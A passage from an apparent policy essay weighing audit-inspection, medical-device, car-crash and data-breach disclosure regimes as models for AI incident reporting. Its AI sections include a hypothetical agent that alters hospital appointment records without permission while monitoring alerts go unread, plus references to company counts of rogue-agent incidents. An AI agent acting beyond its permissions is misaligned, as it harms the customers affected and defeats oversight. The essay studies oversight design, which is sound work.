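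The Board dated its report on that inspection 4 November 2022 and left the criticism out of the public version. Deloitte failed to satisfy the Board by the deadline of 4 November 2023. On 3 February 2025, the Board published the criticism, along with withheld parts of ten other reports (PCAOB (2025)). This was 27 months after the original report and more than four years after the end of the period Deloitte had audited.

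It was the fourth inspection in a row to find this fault, as Thomson Reuters reported in *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year*. Two earlier rounds had taken even longer to become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Deloitte Cited For Not Disclosing Auditor Financial Ties* (2023) and Flook and Ho's *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte for the Same Quality Control Problems Three Years*.

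| Inspection | Original report | Criticism published | Partners and principals who failed to report | Managing directors and managers who failed to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | April 2020 | 24 January 2023 | 26% | 38% |
| 2020 | 30 September 2021 | 23 July 2024 | 25% | 39% |
| 2021 | 4 November 2022 | 3 February 2025 | 20% | 33% |

Evidently, neither the threat of publication nor publication itself was enough to make Deloitte fix the problem quickly. When the Board first published the criticism in January 2023, Deloitte had more than nine months left to deal with the version in its latest report, and it still missed the deadline. Deloitte said it had begun a multi-year effort that included technology for spotting conflicts of interest in real time. It may have needed more than a year, in which case the rule punished it for being slow rather than for refusing to act.

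The Board is also slow, and the law sets no deadline for its verdict, although it sets one for the firm. In 2025, the Board published criticisms of the accounting firm BDO USA from a report dated December 2020. CPA Practice Advisor noted that, for firms inspected every three years, delays mean that work covered by the next inspection can begin before the Board has ruled on the firm's fixes from the last one.

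### Whether inspections improve audits

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing auditors that the Board could inspect with auditors that it could not. Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 study made this comparison for foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors were in countries that kept the Board's inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. However, countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits.

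In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett compared companies that the new regime reached at different times. They found that investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the Board's oversight, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study separates the effect of publishing the reports from that of the inspections.

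The Board's own figures are harder to interpret, because it inspects a different mix of audits each time and mostly picks risky ones. For that reason, it warns against comparing years or firms. Across all the firms it inspected, the share of reviewed audits with insufficient evidence rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024 (Ho, 2025, *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*). The Big Four's combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, while BDO and Grant Thornton were still at 34% and 33% (Thomson Reuters, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

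George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the Board's legal office, doubts that the Big Four improved that much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Kramer estimates the odds that chance explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000, and that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The report dates are also odd, because all four reports had the same date in 2025 but were spread over nine weeks in 2026. Kramer suspects that the Board, or less probably the SEC, removed some findings after firms objected.

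Kramer's calculation treats the audits from the two years as comparable, but the Board says they may not be. Kramer also admits that the theory is speculation. But the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret, so outsiders can't check the inspectors' work or test the theory, and officials would struggle to disprove it.

Firms have also tried to find out in advance which audits inspectors will examine. In January 2018, federal prosecutors charged six people over leaks of the Board's confidential lists of KPMG audits it planned to inspect. KPMG could use the lists to improve those files before inspectors saw them, so that the inspection results would look better than its ordinary work. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case. AI evaluators face the same problem when their test questions leak to developers.

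### The Board under pressure

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the Board's members and made it cut its budget and staff. The Board completed 37 enforcement actions that year, 27% fewer than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. It has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, down from $362.1 million in 2026, but still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

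The PCAOB still publishes criticisms that firms fail to address, and it announced two more such cases on 1 September (PCAOB (2026)). A new standard for firms' quality controls takes effect on 15 December, after final approval from the SEC in November (CPA Practice Advisor (2026)). In June, the Board had proposed dropping some of the standard's requirements, including the requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their controls (Corso (2026)).

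PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) proposed a bigger change to the inspections themselves. They would concentrate on firms' quality controls, and reviews of individual audits would mainly support that work. The argument for this is that bad audits usually come from bad systems, and the Board now infers the state of a whole firm from a few dozen audit files.

The PCAOB publishes failures in individual audits straight away, but the law keeps its criticisms of quality controls secret for at least a year. If inspectors spend more time on controls, more of what they find could end up in Part II, the secret part of the report. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis said that the Board did not intend to move findings into less visible parts of its reports. Outsiders will find that hard to judge because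 they don't know what Part II contains.

### How this could work for an AI developer

Suppose a government inspector visits an AI developer called Halden in spring 2028 and reviews 60 cases in which its agents worked for customers. The inspector's report names Halden and describes three failures. One involves "Customer A – Health Care", a hospital group whose agent changed appointment records without permission. Halden's monitoring system raised an alert, but nobody read it for nine days. The inspector withholds the hospital group's name because the group wasn't at fault. OpenAI similarly called one victim of its agents "Organization 1", but OpenAI itself chose what to leave out.

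In the secret part of the report, the inspector criticises Halden for having no rule about who must read alerts or who can shut down an agent. The inspector gives Halden 90 days to fix this rather than twelve months, because developers often replace their models in less than a year. To keep the criticism secret, Halden must show by 30 August that trained staff are on duty at all hours and that they stopped an agent promptly in an unannounced drill. Otherwise, the inspector publishes the criticism by 29 September. If the process took as long as it did in Deloitte's latest case, the public would have to wait until September 2030.

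The audit model would need two changes. First, someone must tell the hospital group immediately, because Customer A's records have been altered, whereas a bad audit may do the client no harm. Second, Halden's other customers need a warning if their agents could also alter records.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw in an agent could also help attackers, which was not a risk with Deloitte's unreported investments. The inspector could publish that Halden ignored alerts without explaining how to trigger the flaw. If even a general description would be dangerous, the threat to publish would not be credible, and the regulator would need another penalty, such as suspending the model.

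AI regulators lack much of what makes the Board's system work. The Board measures audits against detailed written standards, while AI developers in California write their own. It also inspects firms on a schedule, whether or not it suspects a problem. Neither California's Office of Emergency Services nor the European Commission is required to do this. In one round, the Board's inspectors examined parts of more than 880 audits, according to PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*. The EU AI Office's small safety staff would struggle to match this scale.

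An AI inspector would also need a legal duty to publish. Kramer writes that no American regulator with inspection powers, other than the audit regulator, has to issue a public report on every inspection. The confidentiality rules in California and the EU mostly discourage officials from publishing.

Congress requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if a foreign government prevents the Board from inspecting the company's auditor for two years in a row. A comparable AI law could keep a model off the market until its developer let inspectors in.

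None of this would protect an AI inspector from political pressure, which could be severe because the inspector would oversee a few very powerful companies. A partial remedy would be to require the inspector to publish a note, even one without details, whenever it dropped or softened a finding after a developer objected. Kramer would have known from such notes whether the Big Four's reports had changed between draft and publication.

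## Public databases of medical device failures and car crashes

The audit regulator names the audit firm but not its client. Two other American regulators publish reports of individual failures under the manufacturer's name. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for crashes of cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. Both allow exceptions. The FDA's exceptions grew until, for some devices, the public database left out nearly everything the agency knew about failures.

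### Who reports a faulty device

A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days if one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, but Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up 90% of the agency's central database.

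For many years the public read medical device reports in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new Adverse Event Monitoring System would replace it in May. Chen's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026) describes the new system as the main public source by June. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the launch did not change the requirements for submitting reports. A public report names the device and its maker and describes what went wrong, but does not identify the patient.

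Surgeons can search the database for problems others have had with a device. Douglas Kwazneski did this after a surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up during an operation to remove an appendix, but found nothing. Kwazneski then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

### The reports that went into spreadsheets

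Makers of surgical staplers had been reporting malfunctions to the FDA, but in a part of its records that surgeons couldn't see. In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* exposed this arrangement, which the agency called alternative summary reporting.

The FDA was receiving thousands of reports about medical devices a month and had about 15 people to review them. Many described the same known problem in almost the same words. To save time, Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, proposed that makers of certain devices send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead. Reviewers could then look for new problems or a sudden rise in old ones. Deaths still had to go into the public database, and when the programme started it covered only a few devices, which the agency listed publicly.

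The agency later stopped publishing the list, and the programme kept growing. In 2017, manufacturers reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions through it. According to FDA figures reported by MedTech Dive, the agency granted 108 exemptions and received more than six million reports between 1997 and June 2019. KFF Health News reported that the released records include 5.7 million injuries and malfunctions.

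In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one. A search of MAUDE would have found fewer than 1% of that year's stapler reports. Because 84 is a believable number for a device that rarely fails, it might have raised less suspicion than an empty database. A former manager at a device firm told KFF Health News that sales staff could print out only the public reports to make their product look better.

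The figures were misleading again when the exemptions ended. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving its staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. A researcher who didn't know about the exemption could have concluded that the staples had suddenly become much more dangerous.

The FDA had granted other exemptions, some of which covered deaths. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits, with as many as 1,175 patients in a single filing. Companies could also summarise deaths recorded in medical societies' registries. Edwards Lifesciences reported more than 1,800 deaths of patients with one of its heart valves in this way between 2016 and early 2019. These reports don't establish that the valve caused the deaths, and the public could see almost no detail from which to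 judge.

Few people knew enough about the summary programme to object to it. Robert Califf, who had led the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of it. Reporters found it by searching public records for passing references and then questioning the FDA for months. KFF Health News later reported that the detailed reports were available only through freedom of information requests, which could take up to two years.

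The FDA defended the programme by saying that it covered "specific well-known and well-characterized events" (quoted in Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*). Surgeons choosing a stapler evidently did not know these events well, although the FDA's reviewers did.

The FDA revoked most of the exemptions in 2017, then closed the programme and released the reports in June 2019. The last 13 manufacturers to lose their exemptions made dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes, according to Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. 24 June 2019. Jeff Shuren* (2019). ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* reports that breast implant makers had used summary reports to conceal apparent injuries, which eventually numbered more than 350,000. In 2021 the FDA tightened its oversight of surgical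 staplers.

Under rules the agency finalised in 2018, makers of more than 5,600 types of device may still combine malfunctions in one summary report, but they must file it publicly. This is a better compromise because readers at least know that the summary exists.

An AI regulator might face the same flood of near-identical reports if it required developers to report every near miss. It could reasonably let them report minor cases in groups, as long as it published a list of the exemptions and the number of cases in each group. California's rule that developers must describe their redactions would not be enough, because an exemption can keep a whole document from the public.

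### What car companies must file

NHTSA's crash order covers "Level 2" driver assistance and automated driving systems. With Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The agency first issued the order in 2021, and the current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

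The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. This makes it clear who has to report, whereas outsiders often can't tell which AI developers California's law covers.

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies cannot leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The report is due within five days if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed away, and many crashes that only damaged property go into monthly reports.

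The five days begin when the company receives notice of an alleged crash, even if the notice is an unverified news story or lawsuit. NHTSA says it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. It also wants to limit companies' discretion over what to report.

NHTSA has had trouble with vaguer rules. Wei and Heim describe defect investigations in which it was unclear which documents carmakers had to hand over. The companies denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers or said that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One company later recalled vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified. It is much easier to establish that an air bag went off than that a model's deception "materially" increased the risk of catastrophe, a judgment California leaves to developers.

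The fines are also larger than California's. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### The 2025 amendment and the order's future

The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and reduced the number of reports. NHTSA ended a one-day reporting deadline for some crashes and set a $1,000 damage threshold for many minor crashes. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information.

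Companies no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 driver-assistance system just because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* singled this out as the most notable change. A crash that wrecked a car could now be missing from the data if no one was taken to hospital and no air bag went off. Researchers comparing data from 2024 and 2026 therefore need to allow for the new rule before concluding that the systems have improved.

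NHTSA also dropped the requirement to file a report in months with no crashes. This saves paperwork, but the monthly reports let the agency catch a company that falsely claimed to have had no crashes. When a company files nothing, it is harder to tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so regular statements of this kind would create little paperwork.

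In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published on 26 May, NHTSA said it would keep the order unchanged and asked for approval to continue collecting reports for three more years. It expected about 9,574 reports a year, including updates. The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

NHTSA turned down most of the changes commenters had proposed. It declined to collect data on near misses or companies' total mileage, mainly because of the extra work. It also refused to require independent verification, which it said would slow the reports down. NHTSA does compare the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and it can open an investigation. California's emergency office has no comparable outside evidence about AI models, so the lack of verification is a greater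 weakness there.

### One crash report with and without its details

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal information and anything companies have claimed is confidential. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

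A company that wants to withhold part of the account must mark the exact words and send NHTSA a full copy, a public copy and a justification. The agency can reject the claim, but the public sees the redacted version in the meantime.

In the order's early years, Tesla routinely used this freedom to withhold its crash narratives, while Waymo usually published its own. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) reproduces part of a Waymo report from April 2024. The right-hand column below reconstructs, in the current order's wording, how the same entry would look if Waymo had withheld the version and the whole narrative.

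| Field | Report 30270 as published | The same report, redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Waymo | Waymo |
| Make of car | Jaguar | Jaguar |
| State and time | California, 8.35 p.m. | California, 8.35 p.m. |
| System version | 5th Gen | "Redacted confidential business information" |
| Narrative | An account of the crash that begins "On April X, 2024" | "Redacted confidential business information" |

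Researchers can still learn a fair amount from the redacted version. The raw data has 137 fields, including the car's mileage, how the other vehicle was moving and which part of it was damaged. With thousands of entries, they could find out whether robotaxis get hit from behind more often at night or while turning.

But the fields may show that another car ran into the back of the Jaguar without showing whether the Jaguar had stopped for a pedestrian or braked for no reason. The narrative could explain why it stopped, which would help to show whether the driving system was partly to blame. If a company says that an update fixed the braking, a researcher also needs the system's version to tell which crashes happened after the update.

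Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) objected to the redactions because narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. A few narratives may contain real trade secrets, but a whole narrative is unlikely to be secret when a police officer or the other driver could have described much of the same event.

The published entry for a crash leaves out the day it happened. Aviation's confidential reporting system also leaves out the day, to hide who made the mistake, but every crash report names the company.

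### Why the totals mislead

A total is a poor measure of safety unless readers also know how much the product was used. Suppose company A's cars have 100 crashes over 50 million miles and company B's have 20 over two million. B has fewer crashes, but its rate is five times as high, at ten per million miles against two. Under its order, NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate these rates, and it says it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that the difficulty of the driving matters as well as the distance. A car has more chances to crash in a mile through a crowded city centre than in a mile on an empty road.

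Duplicates also inflate totals. NHTSA warns that it can't always match two reports of the same crash. The problem can be large. In data breach reporting, for example, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that the 8,019 notices shared by state attorneys general and the federal health department in 2025 described 4,080 separate events.

The number of crashes a company reports also depends on how well it monitors its cars. Automated cars usually carry many sensors and send detailed data back to their makers, who are therefore likely to learn of even minor crashes. The maker of an ordinary car with driver assistance may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. If both had the same number of crashes, the company with better monitoring would report more and look worse. NHTSA says companies have also put crashes in the wrong category, reporting driver assistance as automated driving and the reverse.

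Researchers can work around some of these limits. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares automated-driving crashes with human ones using only the order's reports and NHTSA's national sample of crash records. Without mileage, such data can show whether one kind of crash makes up a larger share of robotaxi crashes than of human ones, but not whether robotaxis or people crash more often per mile. Comparing rates per mile depends on companies choosing to publish their mileage. The study cites a comparison of Waymo's crash rates with human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles.

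Counts of rogue-agent incidents need the same caution. OpenAI published 19 cases and said it had searched billions of runs, while Anthropic's first review found three in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. OpenAI's higher count therefore does not show that its models misbehave more. A rate is more useful than a count, but comparing two companies' rates would still be unfair if one company's runs lasted for minutes and the other's for days. An AI incident database would need to record how many runs each company searched and how long they lasted, as well as what it found.

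### Does compulsory disclosure change anything?

The best statistical evidence here concerns data breaches. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses differences in which rules American states adopted and when. For example, only some states require companies to tell the attorney general or another state regulator as well as the people whose data has leaked.

Kesari measured identity theft by the number of reports per 100,000 people in the Federal Trade Commission's yearly figures, which go back to 2000. A simple version of the method compares two states. In Colorado, which adopted a notification law, the rate fell from 92.5 in 2006 to 89 in 2007. In New Mexico, which had no law, it rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's rate would have risen by 4.5 without the law, as New Mexico's did, the law prevented eight reports per 100,000 people (the 3.5 fall plus the avoided 4.5 rise).

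But New Mexico may be a poor comparison for Colorado, so Kesari compared each state that had the rule with a weighted mixture of states without it. Each mixture's identity theft rate had moved in the same way as the real state's before the rule came in. The model also accounted for factors such as internet access, age and education. The estimated effect is the average gap between the real states and their mixtures after the rule came in.

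| Rule | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| Notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed deadline for notification | −9.32% |
| Let individuals sue | −3.40% |
| Cover encrypted data if the key is also stolen | −11.46% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.91% |

Kesari's published figures for the effects of notifying a regulator and closing the encryption loophole are slightly smaller than the 10.1% and 13.1% that Wei and Heim cite, perhaps because Wei and Heim used an earlier version. Both published figures measure changes in identity theft reports, not in complaints about breaches or in the number of breaches that companies had kept quiet about.

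The results are also uncertain because many victims never report identity theft, and the share who do may change. Twenty years of data is short for this method, so Kesari had to leave out states that adopted a rule very early or very late. A national company might improve its security everywhere because of one state's law, which would make the comparison states less useful. The artificial states matched the real ones much less closely for deadlines than for the other rules, so the estimate for deadlines deserves less weight.

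Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed their first laws. Kesari says they also found no effect on identity theft reports. An earlier study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff agreed with Kesari about notifying regulators but found that encryption rules and deadlines were associated with more identity theft. The evidence is therefore stronger for the benefit of notifying regulators than for that of closing the encryption loophole.

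It is less clear why telling a regulator would help. Companies may take more care because an attorney general can sue, as a group of states did over a breach at Uber, which settled for $148 million. But Kesari thinks the results fit better with people protecting themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and finds little sign that fear for a company's reputation is enough. If the benefit comes mostly from warning people, California's confidential AI incident reports won't reproduce it, because the law doesn't require anyone to warn the people at risk.

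The last row of the table shows that identity theft reports rose in states that made companies disclose even breaches they considered low-risk, which complicates the case for making companies report everything. Kesari doubts that the extra notices caused the rise directly. A more likely explanation is that companies in other states had to investigate a breach before they could claim the exception for low-risk breaches, and either the investigation or the hope of avoiding disclosure led them to improve their security.

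In New Jersey, a company does not have to notify customers of a data breach if it establishes that misuse of the data is not reasonably possible, but it must write down its reasoning and keep it for five years. California could easily adapt this rule by requiring an AI developer that decides an incident falls below the legal threshold to do the same and send the state a copy.
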